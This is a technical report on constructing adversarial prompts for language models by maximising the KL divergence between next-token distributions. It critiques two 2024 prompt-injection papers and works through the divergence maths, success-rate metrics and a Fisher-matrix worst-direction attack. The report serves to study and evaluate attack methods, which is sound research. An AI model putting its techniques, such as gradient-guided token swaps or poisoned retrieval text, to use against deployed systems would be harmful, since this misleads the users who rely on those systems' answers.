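# Constructing adversarial prompts by maximising the divergence between a language model's next-token distributions

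## Next-token distributions, divergence and attack text

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has written or altered to make a language model give an answer it would not otherwise give. Researchers use such prompts to find out how easily a model goes wrong. Many of their methods amount to trial and error, such as swapping a word for a synonym or adding a distracting sentence, then checking whether the answer changes. A smaller group of methods uses the probability distribution over possible next words from which the model produces its reply. These methods search for the altered input (the attack prompt) that makes this distribution differ as much as possible from the one that follows the original input (the clean prompt). They usually measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

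Two papers from 2024 apply this objective to models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, April 2024) introduced a method called G2PIA. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, November 2024), by much the same group, revised both the derivation and the way of producing the text. Both papers begin by objecting that earlier attacks of this kind are mostly heuristic and that it is unclear how the heuristics relate to the success rate. An explicit objective would address this problem if the finished text still reflected it. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the distribution is, what the divergence measures, what an attacker can see of either, and how experimenters count a success.

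### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, set out the steps that follow. A look-up table replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers. The transformer, the neural network that does most of the work, takes in the sequence of vectors and returns one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

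p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

In a small example, the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and A is the right answer to some question. (All calculations for this example are this report's own.) If the clean prompt produces the logits 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 14, 4, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 20, gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

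A decoding rule picks a token from this distribution. The simplest rule, described in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025), takes the most probable token, appends it to the input, and runs the model again for the next token. Many systems instead draw the token at random from the distribution, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the exponentials in the example, giving 196, 16, 1 and 1, and raises the probability of A from 0.70 to about 0.92.

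Under the first rule, an attacker can change the answer only by making another token more probable than A. Under random drawing, any change in A's probability changes how often the model answers A. At temperature 1, the model in the example already answers wrongly three times in ten on the clean prompt.

### Entropy and three measures of difference

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), describes a single distribution p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The clean distribution has an entropy of 0.871 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.386. The goal of some attacks is high entropy itself.

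The other three quantities compare two distributions. Write p for the clean distribution and q for the one that follows the attack prompt.

The KL divergence of p from q is KL(p||q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)). It measures how badly q predicts samples from p and is zero only if the two are equal.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tokens.

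Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2, and is ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m).

An attack prompt might produce q = (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10), which has an entropy of 1.089 and makes B more likely than A. Then KL(p||q) = 0.7 ln 7 + 0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.05 ln(1/4) + 0.05 ln(1/2) = 1.038, while KL(q||p) = 0.1 ln(1/7) + 0.6 ln 3 + 0.2 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 2 = 0.811. The two values differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a paper that maximises it has to state the direction. Total variation is ½ (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.60. The average of p and q is (0.40, 0.40, 0.125, 0.075). The KL divergences of p and q from this average are 0.187 and 0.227, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half their sum, 0.207.

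The table sets this attack distribution beside three others, all against the same clean distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05).

| Attack distribution over A, B, C, D | KL, clean to attack | KL, attack to clean | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.038 | 0.811 | 0.600 | 0.207 |
| 0.001, 0.699, 0.20, 0.10 | 4.232 | 1.215 | 0.699 | 0.341 |
| one in a million, about 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 9.067 | 1.223 | 0.700 | 0.344 |
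| 0.70, 0.20, about 0.10, one in a trillion | 1.197 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

In the first three rows the probability of A shrinks towards zero, and KL(p||q) grows without limit. Each further thousandfold reduction adds about 0.7 × ln 1000 = 4.8 nats. The other two measures level off because they have upper limits. Total variation cannot exceed 1, since the absolute differences add up to at most Σ p(v) + Σ q(v) = 2 and the formula halves this sum. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, because m(v) is at least half of p(v) and at least half of q(v), so neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2.

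The last row shows a problem with maximising KL. The attack leaves A at 0.70 and moves almost all of D's small probability to C. A reader of the model's output would hardly notice the change, yet the KL divergence is higher than in the first row, where the most probable answer changed. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, justify using KL partly by Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most the square root of KL/2. This is a good reason for them because they minimise KL, which forces total variation to be small as well. It doesn't carry over to maximising KL, since total variation can stay small when KL is large.

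KL divergence can also be infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p allows. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states that, for the divergence to be finite, q must be positive wherever p is. Softmax satisfies this condition because an exponential is never exactly zero, but a decoding rule that keeps only the most likely tokens can violate it.

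The comparison so far covers one token, but an answer usually has many. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is a sum of next-token divergences, each averaged over the beginnings that p would produce. This sum can't be computed by going through every possible string, because there are infinitely many. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) instead draw strings from p, compute the exact next-token divergence at each position, and add these up. Their estimate is unbiased and varies no more than the common alternative, which averages the log-ratio over sampled strings and can come out negative. They must assume that the total divergence is finite.

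These sums can be large for harmless reasons. Melamed and colleagues collected 100 outputs for each of a set of ordinary prompts and asked GPT-4 to write a prompt that could have produced them. In the five examples in their introduction, GPT-4's readable reconstructions have a KL divergence of 12.9 to 19.4 from the originals. The highest figure is for a request for two ways to aerate soil, which GPT-4 turned into a question about aerating the soil in one's garden. Much of that divergence presumably comes from the wording of the reply, since opening the first sentence differently adds a lot to the KL divergence even when the reply says nothing false.

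The term "divergence attack" has another meaning in research on extracting training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) uses it for a prompt that makes ChatGPT depart from its normal chat behaviour and sometimes repeat text it memorised in training. This attack does not maximise a divergence between distributions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarises the work, also uses "diverges" only to describe the model's behaviour.

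### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the victim model (the model under attack) determines how much of this they can compute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. The weights matter most here, because with them the attacker can calculate the KL divergence for any prompt and its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would raise the divergence fastest. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the responses to their queries, and gray-box attacks fall in between.

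Black-box attacks differ in what the model returns. In what NIST calls a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence scores or logits. An attacker who receives the full set can compute the KL divergence of each candidate prompt with one query, and can estimate a gradient from the differences between candidates. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the final label, or text in the case of a language model, and one reply reveals very little about the underlying distribution. NIST identifies the number of queries as the main difficulty in both cases, though recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000.

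A query-free attacker constructs the text without sending any input to the victim model. One option is to develop a white-box attack on another model and hope that it transfers to the victim. The two 2024 papers, which both describe their methods as query-free, instead replace the divergence with a distance between embeddings of whole texts, computed by a separate, public model. A query-free attacker never observes p or q, so any claim the attacker makes about the KL divergence between them rests on assumptions about how the victim maps inputs to outputs.

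### What the attacker wants

NIST also distinguishes targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for a specific wrong output, from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong output will do. Untargeted attacks on language models often aim only to change the output, even if the new output is not wrong.

Targeted objectives are common in work on language models. Xu and Parhi describe one called PoisonedRAG, which plants a text in a database that the model consults, and chooses the text so as to maximise the probability of an answer that the attacker picked beforehand. To maximise that probability is to minimise its negative logarithm. For a chosen continuation y* and a prompt x, the loss is

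L(x) = −ln P(y*|x),

which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens of y*, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

This loss is a KL divergence. Let δ be the point mass on y*, the distribution that gives y* probability 1 and every other continuation 0. In KL(δ||P) = Σ δ(y) ln(δ(y)/P(y|x)), only the y* term remains, and it equals ln(1/P(y*|x)) = L(x). If an attacker in the four-token example wants the answer C, the clean prompt has a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and the first attack prompt has a loss of −ln 0.20 = 1.61.

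So the standard targeted attack minimises the divergence from a distribution that the attacker wants, whereas the methods discussed here maximise the divergence from one that the attacker wants to leave. The minimised loss has a lower bound of zero, and a value near zero means that the model will almost surely produce y*. Maximisation has no target distribution, and the formula sets no upper bound on the divergence. A high value also does not indicate which tokens gained probability, as the last row of the table shows.

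A given prompt length allows only finitely many prompts, so the divergence they can produce has a maximum. The model also limits which distributions a prompt can produce. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that would bring GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama 3 models as close as possible to a given next-token distribution. Targets of moderate entropy were harder to approximate than those with very low or very high entropy, even when the search could use vectors that correspond to no token. The largest divergence that ordinary text can reach therefore has to be determined empirically for each model.

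### Counting successes

Experiments on black-box attacks rarely report a divergence. They report how many questions the model gets right, with three figures that the Target-driven Attack paper defines clearly. Let D be the set of test questions and T the subset that the model answers correctly on the clean prompt. Clean accuracy is |T|/|D|. Attack accuracy is the number of questions in T that the model still answers correctly on the attack prompt, divided by |D|. Attack success rate is the number of questions in T that it now answers wrongly, divided by |T|. If k questions in T survive the attack, the success rate is (|T| − k)/|T| = 1 − k/|T|, and dividing k and |T| by |D| gives

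attack success rate = 1 − attack accuracy / clean accuracy.

The G2PIA paper states the same relation, but the relation does not follow from the paper's printed definitions, which invert clean accuracy, as |D|/|T|, and calculate the success rate over all of D. The reported results do fit the relation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 72.12%, an attack accuracy of 37.80% and a success rate of 47.60%. The relation gives 1 − 37.80/72.12 = 47.59%, whereas the printed definition would give 62.20% (own arithmetic).

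It matters whether attack accuracy counts only the questions in T, because an altered prompt can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before an attack, and afterwards answers 35 of those correctly plus 5 that it first got wrong. The success rate over T is 50%, but attack accuracy over all 100 questions is 40%, which gives a rate of 1 − 40/70 = 43% (own arithmetic). *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the version over all questions as the performance drop rate and notes that it is negative when the altered prompts help. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) also uses it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it beside a formula for attack success rate that, read literally, divides by zero for every question the model first got wrong.

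None of these versions subtracts the errors the model would have made without the attack. A model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the four-token example, at temperature 1, an "attack" that changed nothing would have a success rate of 30%.

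## The objective: moving the output away from the clean answer

Both papers start with a condition on texts and bring in probabilities later. Let t be the clean text, t' the attack text, and M(t) and M(t') the victim's answers to them. In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues look for a t' such that

D(M(t), M(t')) ≥ ε and D(t, t') < ε.

Here D is a distance between the meanings of two texts, ε is a small threshold, and M(t) is assumed to be the correct answer. The attack must change the meaning of the answer by at least ε while changing the meaning of the question by less than ε. Zhang and colleagues' Target-driven Attack paper imposes the same two conditions.

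With the same threshold ε for the question and the answer, a larger ε lets the question change more but also requires the answer to change more, and there is no obvious reason to tie the two together. Distance in meaning is also an imprecise test of whether an answer is wrong. "She has 12 apples left" and "She has 13 apples left" are close by most automatic measures, but at most one of them is right. In their experiments, both groups count wrong answers instead.

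### From different answers to a large divergence

A query-free attacker never sees M(t') and so can't check the condition on the answers. Both papers replace it with an objective about probabilities. They represent the two texts by embeddings x and x', and the answer by an embedding y. The G2PIA paper treats text generation as a classification problem in which every possible answer is a category of its own, while the Target-driven Attack paper lets y range over a continuous space. In both, y stands for a whole answer, and the victim returns the y with the highest probability p(y|x). The attacker's problem becomes

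maximise KL(p(y|x) || p(y|x')) over x'.

Treating the reply as the most probable whole answer is a simplification, even for a model that always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. The model begins with A, but each answer beginning with A has probability 0.3, so the most probable whole answer is the one beginning with B, at 0.4.

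If p(y|x) and p(y|x') are equal for every y, the most probable answer is the same for both prompts. So if the most probable answers differ, the two distributions must differ for at least one y. (The G2PIA paper calls this the converse, but it is the contrapositive, which is why it follows.) Different distributions are therefore necessary for different answers, and on this basis both papers maximise the KL divergence to make different answers more likely.

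That last step does not follow. The contrapositive only requires the divergence to be above zero, and almost any edit achieves that, since even an extra comma changes the input vectors and slightly changes the logits. Neither derivation supports the separate claim that a larger divergence makes a changed answer more likely.

### How much divergence a changed answer needs

The claim is easiest to test on a single token, with a model that always outputs the most probable one. Let a be the top token of the clean distribution p and b the runner-up. The smallest KL(p||q) at which b draws level with a comes from setting q(a) = q(b) = s and minimising over everything else. The Lagrange conditions require p(v)/q(v) to equal the same constant for every other token v, and (p(a) + p(b))/2s to equal that constant too. Since both distributions add up to 1, the constant is 1. The cheapest attack therefore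 leaves all other tokens alone and splits the joint probability of a and b evenly, at a cost of

p(a) ln(2p(a)/(p(a)+p(b))) + p(b) ln(2p(b)/(p(a)+p(b))).

For a clean distribution of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the smallest KL divergence at which the top two tokens tie is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.475) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.475) = 0.0013 nats. A divergence slightly above that can change the answer.

If the clean distribution is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and an attack produces (0.90, 0.0999999, 0.0000001), the divergence is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.0999999) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.0000001) = 0.62 nats, about 470 times as much, and the top token still has a probability of 0.90. A divergence of only 0.46 nats is enough to bring another token level with the top one, so the attack has moved the distribution further than it needed to without changing the answer (own arithmetic).

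Making tokens a and b equally likely never requires a divergence of more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however confident the model is. The minimum divergence required is p(a) + p(b) multiplied by the difference between ln 2 and the entropy of the split between a and b, where the first factor is at most 1 and the second at most ln 2. A divergence of several nats on one token is more than enough to change any answer, but the attacker may have reached it by changing the probabilities of other tokens instead.

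A small enough divergence does guarantee that the answer stays the same, which is useful to a defender. The answer can't change while the divergence is below the minimum needed to produce a tie. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a result of this kind for image classifiers. They add random noise to an image many times and record how often the classifier picks each class. If an altered image has a different top class from the original, the Rényi divergence between the two images' class frequencies must be at least a certain value, which depends only on the two largest frequencies for the original. Since the noise also limits how far a small alteration can move the frequencies, they can certify that no alteration below a given size changes the class, but they can't certify anything about larger alterations.

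Rényi divergence is a family of measures with a parameter α. It tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1, as stated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which restates the result. In that limit the bound becomes −ln(1 − (√p(a) − √p(b))²). It applies to KL(q||p), while the attack papers use the opposite direction. The table gives the smallest divergence that produces a tie, in both directions (own arithmetic).

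| Clean distribution | Least KL for a tie, clean to attack | Least KL for a tie, attack to clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.463 | 0.746 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.658 | 1.926 |

The first row also shows why the effect of a given divergence depends on the question. A divergence of 0.01 nats could change the model's answer to a question on which it is nearly undecided, but not its answer to any of the others.

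### The choice of direction

The forward direction, KL(p||q), weights each token by its probability after the clean prompt. It rises when the attack makes tokens that were probable after the clean prompt improbable, regardless of where their probability goes. The reverse direction, KL(q||p), weights each token by its probability after the attack prompt, so it rises when the attack moves probability to tokens that were improbable after the clean prompt.

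Both papers write out the forward direction of the divergence. In their derivations, the reverse direction would give the same value, because the Target-driven Attack paper uses an approximation for small changes and the G2PIA paper assumes Gaussian distributions. But the direction matters a good deal for a model's actual distributions.

The forward divergence has no upper limit, even when only improbable tokens change. In the example with (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), each tenfold reduction in the third token's probability adds 0.05 × ln 10 = 0.12 nats. A single very rare token is less of a problem. If its clean probability is 0.001, its logit would have to fall by about 1,000 relative to the others to add one nat, which is far outside the normal range. Groups of rare tokens are a more realistic concern. If the top token has a probability of 0.90, thousands of others share the remaining 0.10, and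 an attack lowers the logits of all the others by 10, the divergence is 0.1 × 10 + ln 0.9 = 0.89 nats (own arithmetic). This is more than is needed to change the answer, yet the attack only makes the model almost certain of its original answer.

The reverse divergence does have a maximum. In the same three-token example it is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats, which an attack reaches by giving all the probability to one of the two improbable tokens. While the original token stays on top, or level with the others, the reverse divergence can't exceed 0.93 nats, the value when all three are equally likely. Any higher value therefore means the answer has changed (own arithmetic). This threshold rises steeply with the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, an attack can spread nearly all the probability over very improbable ones and still leave the original token on top.

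A bounded measure would remove the incentive to focus on tiny probabilities. The harmless change that scored 0.62 nats has a total variation of 0.05 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.022, whereas a tie in the same example requires a total variation of 0.425. But these measures also rise when the model becomes more confident of its original answer, so an attacker can't tell from them which way the output has moved.

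A margin loss does. One common form is

m(q) = max ln q(v) − ln q(a), with the maximum taken over all tokens v other than a.

The loss is positive exactly when another token has become more probable than the original one. In the harmless example it rises from −2.89 to −2.20, so the attacker can see that the answer is still far from changing. For the near-tie it starts at −0.11. The attacker can also cap the loss at a small positive value, so that the search gains nothing more once the answer has changed. If the model samples its tokens at random, a better objective is −ln q(a), the KL divergence from a point mass on the original token. It has no upper limit either, but it rises only when that token's probability falls.

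Both alternatives require the attacker to know the original answer and see the victim's probabilities. The KL divergence also depends on those probabilities, which a query-free attacker cannot see. KL's advantage for the two papers is that, under further assumptions, it reduces to a formula in x and x' alone.

### From one token to a whole answer

Since y is a whole answer in both papers, the objective concerns the distribution over complete replies. Let P and Q be these distributions for the clean and the attack prompt. The divergence between them is a sum of next-token divergences, which the chain rule writes out as

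KL(P||Q) = Σ over positions n of the average, over beginnings y₁…yₙ₋₁ drawn from P, of KL(P(·|y₁…yₙ₋₁) || Q(·|y₁…yₙ₋₁)).

The beginnings, or prefixes, have to come from the first distribution because KL(P||Q) weights every reply y by P(y). In a two-token example, the clean prompt gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first token, and the attack prompt reverses them. After A, both prompts lead to the same second token. After B, the clean prompt gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the attack prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first position contributes 0.8 ln 9 = 1.76 nats, and the second contributes nothing after A and 0.51 nats after B. With prefixes from the clean distribution, the total is 1.76 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 1.81 nats, which is the exact KL divergence between the two distributions over replies. With prefixes from the attack distribution, it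 would be 2.22 nats. Using one fixed reply for the prefix gives 1.76 nats if the reply begins with A and 2.27 if it begins with B (own arithmetic).

Fixed prefixes are common because they avoid the need to generate text. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, use them in a training method that does nearly the opposite of these attacks. They train a model to answer questions about images in the same way however the instruction is worded. An adversary alters the instruction's embeddings to lower the model's reward, and a penalty then keeps the KL divergence from the altered prompt's distribution to the clean one's small. They explain that the penalty would add up to the whole-answer divergence if the prefixes came from the first distribution, here the altered prompt's. Their implementation takes the prefixes from fixed text, so they call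 the penalty a surrogate.

With this method, accuracy on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, fell by 0.8 points when the instructions were reworded, compared with 6.7 points after standard reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about KL itself, because tests of the separate components could not establish that the adversary was necessary for the gain. The tests also do not show whether lowering the per-token divergence lowers the divergence between the final answers.

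The divergence between full replies can be very different from the divergence between final answers. Tang and colleagues use the data-processing inequality, a standard result under which extracting the final answer from a reply can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. The divergence between full replies is therefore an upper bound on the divergence between answers. A small bound assures a defender that the answers have changed little, but an attacker who raises the bound may not have changed the answers at all. Suppose the clean prompt leads to "The answer is 12" 98% of the time and to "12" otherwise, and an attack prompt reverses these proportions. The divergence is then 0.96 ln 49 ≈ 3.7 nats between replies and zero between answers (own arithmetic).

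The forward direction, KL(P||Q), takes less computation to estimate than KL(Q||P). An attacker samples replies to the clean prompt once and then only needs to compute their probability under each candidate attack prompt, whereas KL(Q||P) requires new samples for every candidate. But an attacker who uses KL(P||Q) never looks at the victim's replies to the attack.

A popular estimator that Amini and colleagues examine is a poor choice for attacks, which try to drive P and Q apart. It adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to the log-ratio of each sampled reply, a term that averages to zero and keeps every estimate non-negative. They found that its variance can be unbounded. The variance of the added ratio is Σ Q(y)²/P(y) − 1, and a single reply whose probability an attack raises from one in a million to 0.7 contributes 490,000 to this sum (own arithmetic). The estimator is widely used in fine-tuning, where P and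 Q usually stay close.

### The same divergence with the opposite sign

Melamed and colleagues minimise the whole-answer divergence that the attack papers want to maximise. They begin with an ordinary prompt x, sample n replies d₁, …, dₙ to it, and estimate the divergence of another prompt x' as

(1/n) Σ [ln P(dᵢ|x) − ln P(dᵢ|x')].

The first term does not depend on x', so minimising the estimate is the same as finding the prompt that makes the sampled replies most probable. An attacker can instead maximise the estimate by looking for the prompt that makes those replies least probable. Both searches repeatedly swap single tokens, and they need the model's gradients to choose promising swaps.

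The researchers ran this search for 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B, starting from GPT-4's readable reconstruction of each prompt. The result was closer to the original than GPT-4's version in 92% of cases. In the five examples in their introduction, the divergence was between 1.6 and 4.4 nats, compared with more than 12 for each of GPT-4's versions. The resulting prompts, which the researchers call evil twins, are mostly gibberish with a few recognisable words from the original. A penalty on unnatural text made them more readable but moved them further from the original in 70% of cases.

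The twins also work on other models. When the researchers gave the 100 twins from Vicuna to other systems and had GPT-4 rate how well the responses answered the original prompts, 75 received the top rating on Gemini Pro and 62 on GPT-4, but only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. Within the Pythia family, which contains the same design in several sizes, twins transferred well from large models to small ones but less well from small to large. An attacker who maximises the divergence on a public model would need prompts with large divergences to transfer similarly, but these experiments only cover small divergences.

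When the researchers replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the divergence generally rose more for the twins than for the original prompts. This suggests that the twins depend on many of their tokens rather than on a few words surrounded by padding. When the tokens were shuffled, the twins were less sensitive to order than the originals on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, more sensitive on Mistral, and about the same on Vicuna.

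Divergence does not reliably follow human judgements of meaning. A string of nonsense can be closer to the original prompt than a readable paraphrase is. If a harmless rewording produces a divergence of more than ten nats, an attacker who maximises divergence among prompts with the same meaning may just find the rewording that most changes the style of the reply. Lowering the probability of every sampled reply doesn't rule out a correct answer either, because the model can express the same answer in many other ways.

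### Keeping the question the same

As written in the two papers, the maximisation over x' has no constraint on meaning, so an unrelated question would solve it. If the clean prompt asks for the capital of France, the model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.99. If the attack prompt asks for the product of two numbers, the probability of "Paris" might be one in a hundred million. That one token contributes 0.99 ln(0.99/0.00000001) = 18.2 nats to the divergence (own arithmetic), even though the model has made no mistake. The G2PIA paper acknowledges this in its problem definition, where a text that does not preserve the original meaning counts as an attack on some other text.

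The constraint must preserve the correct answer so that a different answer from the model is a wrong one. Similarity of meaning is only a proxy for this. Changing "ate three of her eight apples" to "ate four of her eight apples" barely alters the meaning by most measures, but it changes the correct answer.

G2PIA reintroduces the constraint when it searches for text. It compares the subject, verb and object of the two texts, measuring distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their word vectors, and limits that distance to 0.2 by default. It keeps the subject and replaces the verb, the object or both with synonyms. These steps do not protect the numbers in a mathematics problem, and the method puts a random number between 10 and 100 in each sentence it generates. The Target-driven Attack paper does not check the distance, on the grounds that replacing words with synonyms satisfies the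 constraint implicitly.

G2PIA has another mismatch, between its objective and the prompt given to the victim model. The objective compares the answers to t with the answers to t' alone, but the method inserts t' into t, so the prompt still contains the original question. An unrelated t' would produce a very large divergence if it replaced the question, but it may well have little effect on the answer when it appears beside the question.

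One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on distance in steps from 0.1 to 0.9, and the success rate fell as the limit rose. They suggest that the model treats text too far from the question as noise. Raising the limit only gives an attacker more texts to choose from, so the largest achievable divergence can't fall. If the success rate depended on that divergence, it shouldn't fall either. The experiment isn't a direct test of the objective, because the search accepts the first text that meets its conditions rather than looking for the one with the largest divergence.

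## The quadratic approximation and its worst direction

The exact KL divergence depends on the attack prompt through every layer of the network. But if the attack changes the embeddings by a small amount d, the divergence is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where F is a square matrix that depends on the model and the clean prompt but not on d. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.) An attacker who knows F can use linear algebra to find the most effective small change.

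### Deriving the approximation

Let x be the clean input. For each answer y, let g(y) be the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to x, and H(y) its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Taylor's formula to second order gives

ln p(y|x+d) ≈ ln p(y|x) + g(y)ᵀd + ½ dᵀH(y)d.

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence leaves two terms:

KL(p(y|x) || p(y|x+d)) ≈ −[Σ p(y|x) g(y)]ᵀd − ½ dᵀ[Σ p(y|x) H(y)]d.

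The first term is zero. The gradient of ln p is ∇p/p, so Σ p(y|x) g(y) is the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero.

For the second term, differentiating once more gives H(y) = ∇²p(y|x)/p(y|x) − g(y)g(y)ᵀ. In the average over p, the ∇²p parts add up to zero for the same reason as before, which leaves

KL(p(y|x) || p(y|x+d)) ≈ ½ dᵀFd, with F = Σ p(y|x) g(y)g(y)ᵀ.

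F is the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how precisely observations determine an unknown parameter. Here the parameter is the input, and the weights stay fixed. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, differentiate with respect to the weights instead. Their matrix helps detect adversarial images, but it does not give the effect of changing the input.

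Zhang and colleagues prove the approximation as Theorem 1 of the Target-driven Attack paper, using integrals instead of sums because they treat the answer as continuous. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues had already used the same expansion to maximise the same divergence for image classifiers in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018), which the Target-driven Attack paper does not cite.

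The proof needs two conditions that Theorem 1 omits. The change d must be small, because the expansion drops all terms of third order and above, and p(y|x) must have derivatives at x. The second condition holds for a white-box attacker who alters token embeddings, since the transformer accepts any vectors and its output varies smoothly with them. The condition is doubtful in the black-box setting, where x stands for a whole text. Zhang and colleagues assume a one-to-one correspondence between texts and vectors, but texts can at best correspond to scattered points in a continuous space. The victim model has no output for the vectors in between, so the gradient of ln p(y|x) is undefined unless we also define p(y|x) at those vectors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they cannot confirm whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a language model.

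### The Fisher matrix of a softmax output

F takes a more concrete form when a softmax produces the probabilities. The log-probability of token k is z(k) − ln Σ exp(z(u)). Its gradient with respect to the logits has the entry 1 − p(k) for token k and −p(v) for every other token v. Averaging the products of these gradients over p gives the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the input. The chain rule then gives

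F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

The vector Jd lists how much each logit changes, to first order, when the input changes by d. The number dᵀFd is the variance of these changes when the token is drawn from the clean distribution p. So for small d, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and leaves the distribution unchanged. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive F as the variance of the logit gradients in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*.

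For the same reason, diag(p) − ppᵀ has rank K − 1 for K tokens, so the rank of F is at most K − 1. The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the input affects the output to second order. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has ten classes and 3,072 numbers per image, so F has rank at most 9. A small change in any of the remaining directions, of which at least 3,063 are independent, has no second-order effect.

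A language model has far more tokens than an image classifier has classes, but it computes all its logits by multiplying one hidden vector by a fixed matrix, so the rank of F for the next token can't exceed the length of that vector. If token embeddings are as long as that vector and the prompt has 20 tokens, F is zero in at least 19 out of every 20 independent directions (own arithmetic). For a whole answer, F is a sum of one such matrix per position, by the chain rule, and can have a higher rank. The rank matters because the Target-driven Attack paper then replaces F with the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix, and an inverse always has full rank.

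### The worst direction

Since ½ dᵀFd grows with the square of d's length, an attacker has to limit that length for the maximum to be finite. Suppose the length must equal r. Any d that maximises dᵀFd then satisfies the Lagrange condition Fd = λd, so d is an eigenvector of F and dᵀFd = λr². The best choice is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, which gives a divergence of about ½ λmax r².

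The formula gives d and −d the same value, so it does not determine which way to step. In the four-token example, with clean probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, suppose the attacker can change the logits directly. Then F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, its largest eigenvalue is 0.330, and the top eigenvector is (−0.772, 0.627, 0.073, 0.073). A step of length 1 along this eigenvector mainly lowers the logit of the most probable token, A, and raises that of the runner-up, B. Their probabilities become about 0.40 and 0.46, so B becomes the most probable token. The opposite step raises A's probability to 0.88. The approximation predicts a divergence of 0.165 nats for both steps, while the exact values are 0.191 and 0.132 respectively (own arithmetic).

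Zhao and colleagues choose the eigenvector's sign by checking whether the step raises the model's loss on the correct class, and they reverse the step if it does not. Wei and colleagues' training algorithm has no such check. An eigenvector routine can return either sign, so some of their altered images may be easier to classify than the originals. They also replace each entry of the eigenvector with its sign, so that every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. This fits a limit on the change to each pixel, but the eigenvector is optimal only under a limit on the overall length of the change.

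### Finding the direction without building F

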